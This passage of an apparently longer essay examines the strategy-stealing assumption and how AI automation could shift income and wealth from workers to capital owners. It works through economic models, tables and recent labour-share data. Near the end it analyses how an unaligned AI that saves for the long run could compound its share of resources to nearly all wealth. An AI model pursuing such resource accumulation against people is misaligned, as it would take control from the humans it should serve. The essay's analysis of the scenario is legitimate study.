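Hubinger first defines how strongly an AI optimises for a goal. He ranks all possible actions by how well they serve the goal, then compares the AI with a *quantilizer*, a simple system that picks at random from the top fraction q of those actions. The AI's *optimisation power* for that goal is −log₂ q bits, where q is the fraction at which the quantilizer does as well as the AI. An AI that matches a random choice from the top eighth has 3 bits, and one that matches the top 1,024th has 10. Because the measure depends on rank, it allows a fair comparison between easy and hard goals.

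A way of training AI is then compatible with strategy-stealing if the resulting AI's optimisation power varies little across the goals people might want it to pursue. Hubinger measures this variation by the standard deviation. An AI with 10 bits of optimisation power for making a profit and 3 bits for making a neighbourhood pleasant would do badly on this test, however faithfully it tried to do both.

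Hubinger's own example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. He wants the company to make money, but presumably also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. Suppose his AI tries to do whatever he asks but is far better at making money than at anything else. He might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that his other values will lose out. Even if he did realise, competition from companies with similar systems could leave him little choice. The same imbalance could shift influence between people. If a landlord and a tenants' association use identical AI, and the landlord wants rent while the tenants want a good place to live, the AI may be much more useful to the landlord.

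The definition is limited because its result depends on how much weight each possible action gets before the ranking. Hubinger suggests giving simpler policies more weight. The definition also describes a training method, whereas Christiano's assumption concerns the whole contest. Two principals could both have AI that passes the test and still differ in wealth or in what they are willing to risk.

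A small game shows why willingness to take risks matters. A and B want the same prize, and at most one can win it. A values winning at 3, B winning at 2 and the prize being destroyed at 0. B values winning at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can attack, wait or give up. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of winning the prize and otherwise destroys it. If A waits, B has the same three options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

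If B gets a turn, attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and waiting is worth 1.5, so B attacks. A can foresee this, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while attacking is worth 1.8 and giving up is worth 2. A gives up, and B wins without either side attacking. Both had the same moves and the same odds, but A lost because A cared whether the prize survived in someone else's hands. A could not copy B's indifference without abandoning that concern.

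Taylor's theorem excludes this game because the shares don't always add up to 1. Carlsmith adds that failures of strategy-stealing are different from *negative-sum competition*, in which everyone ends up worse off than under some available alternative. In an arms race, two countries that copy each other perfectly might each start with 10 units and spend 4 on weapons. The race passes the shares test because each country still has half of what remains, but it fails the efficiency test because the total has fallen from 20 to 12.

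### A checklist of conditions

Before relying on the baseline, an assessor should check five conditions.

1. **Is every party's AI equally good at serving its principal?** Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, judged in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another in capabilities. She warned that the situation would be especially precarious if AI began to improve itself very rapidly. Even equally capable companies need not give every customer an equally good agent.

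2. **Does each unit of resources earn the same return whoever holds it?** A large party can imitate a small one by dividing itself into pieces, but a small party can't imitate a strategy that requires a billion-dollar data centre. Taylor's proof protects large coalitions from small rivals. Small principals need the further condition that there are no economies of scale.

3. **Can others find the winning strategy and carry it out?** *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats these as separate requirements that can partly replace each other. A fund that knows only that its competitor trained a model on financial data would need skilled engineers to do the same. With the competitor's code and data, it could copy the strategy without them.

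4. **Does the total stay intact?** If a party can destroy resources, or credibly threaten to, its rivals may have to concede part of their share to prevent it.

5. **Do the parties save equally?** Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Those that leave a share to humans lose ground to those that leave nothing, unless the expected penalty for leaving nothing is at least as large as that share. Among human principals, likewise, anyone who spends or gives away a larger part of her returns will fall behind, even if her AI is as good as everyone else's.

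## Estimating what happens to people who live by their work

A faithful AI system can protect what its principal owns, but it can't give employers a reason to hire her. Imagine a bookkeeper with no savings whose clients all get AI systems that keep their accounts for a hundredth of her fee. Her own system can look for new clients, teach her another trade or argue for a better final payment. But if machines do the other trades just as cheaply, even the best search won't find anyone willing to pay her. She loses her income even though no one has cheated her and every system has done what its principal wanted. Strategy-stealing doesn't help her either, because she has no capital for it to protect, only a wage that depends on what others will pay for her work.

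How much a worker loses depends on how easily capital can replace labour, how much the economy grows in the meantime, and how much capital she owns.

### Substitutes and complements

*Capital* here means everything productive other than labour, such as a barber's scissors, a robot or the computers that run an AI system. Economists measure how readily firms replace labour with capital using the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital. If wages rise by 10 per cent and firms respond with 5 per cent more capital per worker, σ is 0.5.

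The standard way to build σ into a model is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = A[aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a). If firms compete, capital and labour each earn what an extra unit adds to output, and the ratio of capital income to wages is

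(a/(1 − a)) × (K/L)^r

Capital and labour are *gross substitutes* if σ is above 1. In that case r is positive, so more capital per worker raises the capital share. They are *gross complements* if σ is below 1, in which case r is negative and more capital per worker lowers the capital share.

In the example society, capital starts with 35 per cent of income. Suppose capital per person grows tenfold while technology stays the same:

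| σ | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | 5% | 2.1 times as high |
| 1 | 2.2 times as high | 35% | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | 3.1 times as high | 63% | 1.8 times as high |

Wages rise in every row. With σ at 2, workers lose a large part of their share of income but still earn about 76 per cent more. In this model, adding capital never lowers the wage as long as σ is finite. A wage falls when technology changes so that a machine can do the worker's whole job. No employer will then pay her more than it costs to rent the machine, so her wage falls as the rental price falls.

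### Piketty on the past and the future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute strongly, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This concentrates income only if capital keeps earning well as it accumulates, which requires σ to be above 1. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI and robots can do nearly all work.

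They argue that, in the past, capital has not easily replaced labour. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less and workers earn more. The statistics fit this argument. The capital share in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent for centuries, which would be a strange coincidence if firms could easily do without labour. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies also found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

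Inventors' choices also suggest that firms run short of labour, since most inventions save it. If a firm instead had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work, making the robots 1 per cent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent better.

Piketty's main evidence for easy substitution between capital and labor came from Britain and France. In the mid-twentieth century, both had unusually little capital relative to output, and capital's share of income dipped, when complementarity would have raised it. But governments regulated capital heavily in those years. Matthew Rognlie also argued that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions if one excludes housing and properly accounts for depreciation and the prices of capital goods.

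This is strong evidence about machines that need people to run them, but weak evidence about machines that don't. Trammell and Patel argue that once labour is no longer a bottleneck, robots stay useful however many there are, and the share of income that goes to their owners rises towards 100 per cent.

Their definition of "full automation" requires only that capital is abundant and that every good has a machine-made version, or a close substitute, that buyers don't rapidly abandon for the human-made kind as the machine-made one becomes plentiful. People could still have jobs, and they allow in a footnote to the essay that wages might even be very high. The prediction is about labour's share, so it doesn't by itself imply that anyone becomes poorer.

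### What Americans own

If most income came from capital, the distribution of income would resemble the distribution of capital, which is far more unequal. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in the same index fund, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100 per cent. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

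But people at different levels of wealth own different things. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is real estate, usually the family home. An ordinary house plays no part in making chips, robots or energy, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich will compete for single-family homes around Kansas City. They expect company shares to gain much more. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held no stock at all, and the holdings of the rest were very uneven:

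| Americans, by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

These figures give a Gini of 0.90 even if everyone within each group owns the same amount, and the true figure is probably well above that. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel expect the companies built around AI from the beginning to gain the most, and while those companies stay private, most people cannot buy shares in them.

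### The example society after full automation

Suppose automation raises the example society's income from 100 units a year to 1,000, and all of that income goes to capital. Everyone keeps the same share of the capital, as strategy-stealing would suggest.

| | People | Income each, before | Income each, after | Group's share, before | Group's share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 14.65 | 400 | 15% | 40% |
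| Savers | 39 | 1.14 | 14.10 | 45% | 55% |
| Workers | 60 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 41% | 5% |

Each worker loses a wage of 0.65 but gains enough capital income to end up 23 per cent better off. The society therefore passes the floor test, provided prices haven't changed, but it does badly on shares. The workers' combined share falls from 41 per cent to 5 per cent, the owner's income rises from about 22 times a worker's to 480 times, and the Gini coefficient rises from about 0.25 to 0.70.

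The workers used to receive 40.75 units in total and now receive 5 per cent of output, so they break even only if output reaches 815 units, 8.15 times its starting level. That takes 106 years at 2 per cent annual growth and eight years at 30 per cent. If wages vanished when output had only doubled, each worker would receive 0.17 units, a quarter of what she had before. A forecast that the workers will eventually be richer is therefore not enough to pass the floor test, because they also have to get through the years before that. Each saver, by contrast, would receive 1.41 units even with no growth, up from 1.14.

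The result also depends on the workers' small holdings being spread evenly and growing as fast as everyone else's. If 25 of the 60 workers owned nothing, roughly the American proportion for the whole society, the other 35 would receive 1.43 each and the 25 would have no income. The workers' average income would still be 0.83, but the society would fail the floor test. If instead half of the workers' capital income came from houses and did not grow, each worker would receive about 0.43, well below 0.68.

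If the society's capital were distributed like American public stock, the poorer half would receive 0.2 each after the same tenfold growth. They would need output to grow about 33-fold to break even.

Rising prices can also erase the gain. A worker who spent 30 per cent of her old income on rent would be no better off if rents rose by about 75 per cent and other prices stayed the same. The expected weakness in the ordinary housing market would help her as a renter but hurt workers who own their homes.

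### Countries whose main asset is labour

Poor countries resemble workers in that much of what they have to offer is labour. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries use their labour badly, so they can quickly make their workers more productive by importing modern equipment and production methods, while the richest countries have to wait for new technology.

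Full automation could remove the incentive to invest in poor countries. Consider two hypothetical countries with the same technology and a capital share of 35 per cent, with σ equal to 1, where one has ten times as much capital per person. Its income per person is only 2.2 times as high, because capital has diminishing returns. An extra unit of capital earns about 4.5 times as much in the poorer country, so investors have a strong reason to build there. If capital could produce without labour, and each unit produced the same amount wherever it stood, the richer country would have ten times the income and investors would have no particular reason to choose the poorer one.

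Natural resources could still attract investment, as oil has attracted American data centres to the Gulf states. But payments for the use of natural resources make up only about 5 per cent of world income. That small share would limit what the poorest countries could earn from these resources for a long time, even if they owned all of them. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's.

Research on present-day AI also points to a gap between countries, but for different reasons. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimate that AI currently saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. In developing economies, however, a small group of professionals accounts for most of the use, and not having English as an official language is one obstacle to wider adoption. In an earlier IMF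 paper, *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) concluded that advanced economies would probably gain more growth than low-income countries, even if low-income countries prepared better and had better access to data and technology. In both papers, the problem is that poor countries get too little of the technology. Trammell and Patel's worry would remain even if every country had full access to it, because the technology would have removed the reason to invest where labour is cheap.

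### Reasons the labour share might stay higher

People may keep wanting some things that only people can supply. Suppose a household spends 50 on manufactured goods and 50 on care from carers, and always wants one hour of care for each item it buys. If machines cut the price of goods by 90% and the household still spends 100, it will buy more of both, and about 91 of the 100 will go to the carers. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could rise if labour remains a bottleneck for some important goods and services. They expect the effect to end once machines can provide versions of those services that buyers find nearly as good.

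A much weaker taste for human work would be enough to protect the floor. In the society with 1,000 units of income, wages stay at 0.65 each if people spend just 6.5 per cent of income on human labour and the work is spread evenly. The next table shows how a worker's total income depends on the labour share and on growth:

| Labour share | Worker's income if output doubles | Worker's income if output grows tenfold | Workers' combined share |
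|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (as before) | 1.36 | 6.79 | 41% |
| 30% | 0.72 | 3.58 | 21% |
| 6.5% | 0.29 | 1.43 | 9% |
| 0% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 5% |

If the economy grows tenfold, a labour share of 6.5 per cent gives each worker about twice her original income, but workers' combined share is still less than a quarter of what it was. Jobs for human waiters, carers and athletes could therefore protect workers' incomes without coming close to preserving their share of total income.

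Another argument for optimism is comparative advantage. Someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still gain by doing what she is least bad at and trading for the rest. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects that people rely on this idea without considering the case in which AI does everything better. He quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if a model could do all his work for less than it costs him to eat. This is a sound reply to the argument from comparative advantage, which implies that a trade is worthwhile at some wage but does not guarantee that this wage would pay for food.

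The economist Brian Albrecht raises a different objection in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that easy substitution will raise the capital share, but thinks Trammell and Patel jump from a rising share to a share of 100 per cent. The share can reach 100 per cent in two ways. Either σ is infinite, so that people have no comparative advantage in anything, or labour keeps some value but capital grows without limit and dwarfs it.

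The second route requires capital to keep earning enough to make further saving worthwhile. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year for putting off consumption. They must also cover *depreciation*, the value a machine loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. The rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI hardware less valuable, and Albrecht thinks a loss of 30 per cent a year is plausible. With a required return of 3 per cent, each new machine must bring in more than 33 per cent of its price every year, however many machines already exist. If the return on a new machine before depreciation drops below that, accumulation stops. Capital might by then receive 70 or 80 per cent of income, with the rest still going to workers.

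If the labour share stopped at 30 per cent after tenfold growth, each worker in the example would have more than five times her original income. But the objection is weaker if machines can do everything a worker can. Depreciation can limit how many machines people build, but it then raises the worker's wage only by making the competing machine more expensive to rent. Mowshowitz rejects the objection outright, arguing that it applies a model in which labour still matters to a world where capital has fully replaced it.

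Depreciation also affects how to read the shares, because statistics often count output before subtracting it. Suppose wages are 40 out of a gross output of 100 and owners spend 30 on replacing worn-out or obsolete machines. Workers receive 40 per cent of gross output but 57 per cent of the 70 units of net income that people can spend or add to their wealth. In this case the gross figure overstates what owners gain. But depreciation can hurt workers who live on capital income. If the 1,000 units in the automated society were gross output and 300 went on replacements, the workers would share 5 per cent of 700. Each would get 0.58 and fall below the floor.

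Mowshowitz grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, including the unstated ones. Two of these are that humans remain the main owners of capital and that property rights survive at any scale. Faithful AI makes the first easier to accept, since it would manage capital for human principals. It doesn't guarantee the second, because a powerful enough principal could direct it to take what others own.

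Like Frankfurt, he sees little wrong with inequality among people who have plenty, except that great wealth can turn into power. He is more concerned about people with no capital, because once their labour has no value, they must live on government support or private charity, or die. The amount needed would be small in such a rich economy, but the 25 workers who own nothing would depend entirely on others choosing to provide it.

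### Pay and jobs in 2026

US workers received 52.7 per cent of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Yet hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7 per cent over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. On average, people who worked were slightly better off but received a smaller share of what they produced. An average per hour worked doesn't measure what happened to people who lost their jobs or never found one.

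A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. The share was 58 per cent in 1980 and 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). It fell 1.8 points in the latest year, more than a quarter of its fall over the previous 45 years, but quarterly shares also move with the business cycle.

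Most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. Labour's share in the nonfarm business sector peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and was mostly between 54 and 57 per cent from 2010 onwards, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that the economy's recent productivity gains also predate AI. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how much automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record income each contributed to the long decline. Only the part caused by automation would be evidence that capital has become a better substitute for labour.

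Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. As long as the labour share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises the wage. For example, if σ is 1 and the level of technology is set to 1, the wage is s × k^(1 − s), where s is the labour share and k is capital per worker. When k is 10, lowering the labour share from 65 to 43 per cent raises the wage from 1.46 to 1.60, but lowering it to 10 per cent cuts the wage to 0.79. Rising pay early in a transition would therefore be weak evidence about pay later on.

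Figures on lost jobs are also hard to interpret. US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them, about a fifth, to AI, according to the Taiwanese news report *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). They attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in all of 2025, but only 1,265 in October 2026, the lowest monthly figure of that year. Employers choose which reason to give, and announced cuts leave out jobs that firms decide not to fill.

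Unfilled jobs matter most to people who are just starting out. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, says there has been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but sees signs that AI is replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. He also cites evidence that AI is raising demand and adding jobs elsewhere. This is consistent with labour either remaining a bottleneck or ceasing to be one. Pay in occupations where AI systems can already do nearly all the work would be a more telling sign. If people and machines are close substitutes there, wages should start to fall with the price of the AI.

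## Projecting how wealth compounds among owners

The calculations for the automated example society kept everyone's share of the capital fixed. According to Trammell and Patel, inequality would stabilise like this only if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, and nobody's wealth suffered a shock. They expect the richest people to save a larger fraction of their income and earn higher returns than average. Wealth would then concentrate year after year, even if every AI system did exactly what its principal wanted.

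### How fast two fortunes diverge

Suppose someone lives entirely on the income from her wealth, W. She earns a return r each year and saves a fraction s of it, so her wealth grows by srW a year. If she saves half of a 10 per cent return, for example, she gets 5 per cent richer each year. With constant rates, her wealth after t years is

W(t) = W(0) × exp(srt)

Dividing one person's wealth by another's gives the ratio between them:

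W₁(t)/W₂(t) = [W₁(0)/W₂(0)] × exp((s₁r₁ − s₂r₂)t)

The ratio stays the same only if s₁r₁ equals s₂r₂. Otherwise it grows or shrinks exponentially, however small the difference.

In the example society, suppose the owner saves 90 per cent of a 10 per cent return, the savers save 60 per cent of an 8 per cent return, and the workers spend everything they earn. Setting total wealth at the start to 100 gives:

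| | Growth a year | Wealth at the start | Wealth after 50 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 9% | 40 | 3,601 | 85.5% |
| Savers | 4.8% | 55 | 606 | 14.4% |
| Workers | 0% | 5 | 5 | 0.1% |

Nobody has become poorer. The savers are 11 times as rich as before, and each worker still has 0.83 units of capital income, so the society still passes the floor test if prices haven't changed. But the owner's wealth has grown from 28 times a saver's to 232 times.

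### Which differences matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Owner | Savers | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| Savers save 90%, like the owner | 64.1% | 35.8% | 0.1% |
| Savers earn 10%, like the owner | 76.4% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Owner starts with 20%, savers with 75% | 68.4% | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| Workers save 60% of an 8% return | 84.5% | 14.2% | 1.3% |
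| 25 years instead of 50 | 66.9% | 32.2% | 0.9% |

With these numbers, the savers gain more from matching the owner's saving rate than from matching the owner's return. Giving them half of the owner's wealth at the start also helps a lot, but after 24 years the owner is as far ahead of them as before the transfer.

Saving rates matter even more when returns are high. If everyone earned 5 per cent, the owner's wealth relative to the savers' would double every 46 years, but at 30 per cent it would double in less than eight. Rapid growth would get workers past the break-even point sooner, but it would also concentrate wealth sooner.

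Under the formula, whoever starts out richest doesn't always stay richest. A saver who reinvested all of a 10 per cent return would eventually overtake the owner, although it would take about 335 years. In practice the rich tend to save more. Trammell and Patel note that this holds all the way up the income distribution, so the need to pay for food and rent can't be the main reason poorer people save less. A faithful AI could show a saver how much less she will have in 50 years because of what she spends now, but she would still decide how much to save.

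### Why patient people end up with the capital

In 1928, Frank Ramsey concluded that a society whose members differ in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Robert Becker proved in 1980 that if such an economy settles into a constant state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that the most patient household always comes to own all the capital in a finite time.

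The result depends on each household's *time-preference rate*, roughly the return it needs before it will put off spending. Suppose one household needs 3 per cent and another 5 per cent. When capital is scarce and earns 7 per cent, both have a reason to save. As capital accumulates, the return falls. Once it drops below 5 per cent, the impatient household runs down its wealth to spend more, while the patient one keeps saving. The return settles at 3 per cent, and by then the impatient household has only its wage.

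Mitra and Sorger assume that households live forever, foresee all future prices, earn the same return and cannot borrow. They also assume that one household is more patient than all the others and that no household is large enough to influence prices. This last assumption is hard to reconcile with one household owning everything. Under these assumptions, as Hayashi (2020) notes, it makes no difference who started out rich or who earns more.

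The theorem also assumes continuous time. When households make decisions once per period instead, impatient ones can sometimes hold on to capital indefinitely, and in one example even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find that less patient people can also keep some of the capital permanently if the population grows through the arrival of people with no wealth. But these new people need an income before they can save, so this result is less reassuring if wages disappear.

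Full automation would change Ramsey's result in two ways. The impatient households would no longer have wages to fall back on. But the return on capital might no longer fall as capital accumulates, so they might never have a reason to run down their wealth. Suppose that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction. With a constant return and no wages, her best plan is to spend a fixed fraction of her wealth each year, equal to her time-preference rate. The owner in the example spends 1 per cent of his wealth a year and the savers spend 3.2 per cent of theirs. The savers keep getting richer, but the owner's wealth grows faster, so the savers' share of the total shrinks towards zero.

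### Accurate beliefs and willingness to take risks

People also gain or lose wealth according to how well they predict events. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies with *complete markets*, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. They proved that only patience and beliefs, not attitudes toward risk, determine whose consumption dwindles to nothing in the long run.

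In *The Market Organism*, a working paper from the same year, Blume and Easley show how investors with accurate beliefs take wealth from the others. Suppose two equally patient investors bet on a fair coin once a year. One correctly puts the chance of heads at 50 per cent, and the other puts it at 60 per cent. Each divides her money between heads and tails in proportion to the chances she assigns them. Each head multiplies the mistaken investor's wealth, relative to the accurate one's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.96, so her relative wealth falls by about 2 per cent a year on average. After 25 heads and 25 tails, it is 36 per cent of what it was at the start.

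Patience can make up for bad predictions. Blume and Easley give each investor a survival index, log β − I, where β is the weight she gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's, and I measures how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually loses her share of the wealth. In the coin example, I is about 0.02 for the mistaken investor and zero for the accurate one. If the mistaken investor discounted next year's consumption by 2 per cent and the accurate one by 5 per cent, the mistaken investor would end up with everything.

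If everyone had an equally good AI adviser and followed its predictions, people would mostly share the same beliefs but still differ in patience, because a preference for spending now is not a factual error that an adviser can correct.

These results also depend on conditions that an AI boom might break. Blume and Easley assume that the economy's total resources stay below some limit, and they warn that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too fast. When markets are incomplete, an investor with bad judgement can come to dominate the market. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, this happens because she is so optimistic about returns that she saves too much.

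Attitudes to risk matter again if people all save the same fraction, as Trammell and Patel assume when they consider the question. They point to the *Kelly rule*, a formula for choosing how much to risk to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investment gains 50 per cent in good years and loses 40 per cent in bad ones, with equal odds. It earns 5 per cent a year on average, but somebody who invests everything loses 10 per cent over one good year and one bad year, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Under the Kelly rule, she would invest a quarter of her wealth, keep the rest in cash, and gain about 1.25 per cent over the same two years.

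If people save at the same rate and have access to the same investments, those who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. Trammell and Patel say that someone who starts far behind can hope to catch up only by taking bigger risks than the rule recommends, and that she will probably go bust.

### Why returns may differ even with good advice

Even if everyone had an equally good adviser, wealthier people could still earn higher returns, because the cost of finding good investments doesn't grow in proportion to the amount invested. In *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, Best and Dogra (2023) imagine that researching investments full time raises a person's annual return by 5 percentage points. This would earn her an extra $50 million a year if she had a billion dollars, but only $500 if she had $10,000, in which case she would do better to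 get a job.

AI would make investment research cheaper, but someone would still have to pay for it. If an AI system needs $50,000 worth of computing each year to find investments that earn 1 percentage point more, the search pays for itself only on fortunes above $5 million. A saver and a billionaire could get different returns from the same system because the billionaire can afford to run it for longer.

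Rich people currently earn higher returns on their wealth, though researchers disagree about why. Studies that Best and Dogra review found that richer Norwegians earn higher returns even within the same asset class, which suggests that they have better information. In Sweden, the difference came mostly from taking more risk. According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty found that the largest American university endowments also earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns increased with an endowment's initial size.

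Small new firms often grow very fast by taking customers from established ones, and are usually private while they do so. Their founders, early employees and private investors receive most of the gains. The public gets some indirectly, for instance by owning shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19 per cent by late 2025.

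Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep rising, partly because more and more of a firm's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. A firm that explains its technology to the public may give away what makes it valuable. Large investors can study the firm privately, but small investors who can't will offer less for its shares. Extreme inequality would also give firms less reason to sell shares to the public. They do so mainly to raise more money, and they would raise little more if a few people already had almost all the wealth.

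Human founders currently limit how much people who are already wealthy gain from new companies. When someone with a good idea and no money starts a successful company, she keeps part of it, so the investors don't get all the gains. If an AI system has the idea and runs the company, whoever owns that system can also keep the founder's share. New companies would then no longer create many new fortunes.

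### What could make returns more equal

AI could also narrow the difference in returns by making hard-to-assess firms easier to value and by making it cheaper to pool the savings of thousands of small investors. If the 39 savers in the example invested together, they could share the cost of research and begin with a larger fund than the owner. Trammell and Patel describe a race between such improvements and the trend towards private ownership. They doubt that the difference will vanish completely, and think it even less likely that the poor will ever earn higher returns than the rich.

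Best and Dogra raise the possibility that narrowing the difference in returns between managed and unmanaged capital would increase inequality in the long run. In their model, people choose between working for a wage and managing their own capital. Suppose someone gives up a $100,000 salary to manage her capital full-time. If managing raises her return by 5 percentage points, it is worthwhile once she has $2 million. If it raises her return by only half a point, she needs $20 million. So when the difference narrows, people with middling fortunes stop managing, and most run down their wealth because unmanaged capital earns too little. Capital becomes scarcer and earns more, which encourages the remaining managers to accumulate until they are even richer than before.

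Best and Dogra note, as suggestive evidence, that fees on US equity funds fell from over 2 per cent of assets in 1980 to around 1 per cent in 2007, while wealth inequality rose. But other rich countries had access to the same financial innovations without the same increase in inequality, and Best and Dogra leave open how much their mechanism explains. The mechanism also relies on people giving up wages to manage their capital, so it may not apply once wages are gone and AI systems manage the capital. The growth formula gives the simpler prediction that the savers' share falls more slowly if they earn the same return as the owner.

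### When caring about the future is only a one-time advantage

In discussing the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano acknowledged that an unaligned AI might care more about the long run than people do, but argued that this would give it only a one-time advantage. Suppose the AI has 1 per cent of all resources and devotes everything to the long run, while people have 99 per cent and devote a tenth of that, or 9.9 per cent of the total. The AI then controls about 9 per cent of the resources that will shape the long run, but if both sides invest equally well, its share goes no higher.

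In the comments on the post, Wei Dai doubted that the advantage would be one-time, and said that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the universe's potential value. The growth formula shows when his doubt is justified. Suppose that everyone earns a 10 per cent return on their wealth, and that people save a tenth of their income every year instead of setting aside a tenth of their wealth. Their wealth then grows by 1 per cent a year, while the AI's grows by 10 per cent.

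| | AI's share if people set aside a tenth of their wealth | AI's share if people save a tenth of their income |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9% | 1% |
| After 50 years | 9% | 48% |
| After 100 years | 9% | 99% |

The first column counts only resources devoted to the long run, while the second counts all wealth. Christiano's claim holds if people never spend the tenth they set aside and it earns as much as the AI's resources do, but it fails if they keep spending from it.

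Christiano had made the compounding argument himself in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), writing that patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth and that natural selection in general favours whoever cares most about the future. The two claims are compatible if each person has some wishes about the near future and some about the distant future, and invests separately for each. The money for near-term wishes runs out, and the rest grows as fast as the AI's. Real people would need a way to stop themselves from spending their long-term money on near-term wishes. A faithful AI could guard that money for them, but only if they told it in advance to refuse when they later changed their minds.

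The length of the contest also matters. If people save a tenth of their income, the AI's share is still below 2 per cent after five years. Robin Hanson makes the general point in *Long Views Are Competitive* that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but is much less likely to make a profit for decades.

### What has broken up fortunes in the past

Wars, deaths, careless heirs and taxes have all kept wealth from compounding undisturbed. We can use the growth formula to compare how many years each one delays the concentration of wealth. In the example society, the owner's wealth relative to the savers' doubles every 16.5 years, so an event that halves this ratio causes a delay of 16.5 years. A war that destroyed nine-tenths of the owner's wealth and none of the savers' would cause a delay of 55 years. A war that destroyed half of everyone's wealth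 would leave the ratios unchanged, though it could push the workers below the floor.

Trammell and Patel think such shocks could stop if people use AI to make the world more stable. That would be good for almost everyone in other ways, but it would remove one of the few things that have broken up large fortunes.

Death matters because the next generation may not want what the last one wanted. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson observes that people who find ways to grow wealth don't pass the habit on to their grandchildren. He suggests this is because a child shares only half of a parent's genes, which gives parents reason to favour their own present over their child's future.

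Organisations have a similar problem. Christiano gives the example of a foundation whose founder wants it to last for generations. To grow, it has to hire people, and their values gradually pull the foundation's values back towards everyone else's. If its staff were AI systems that reliably pursued the founder's aims, it could grow for centuries without drifting.

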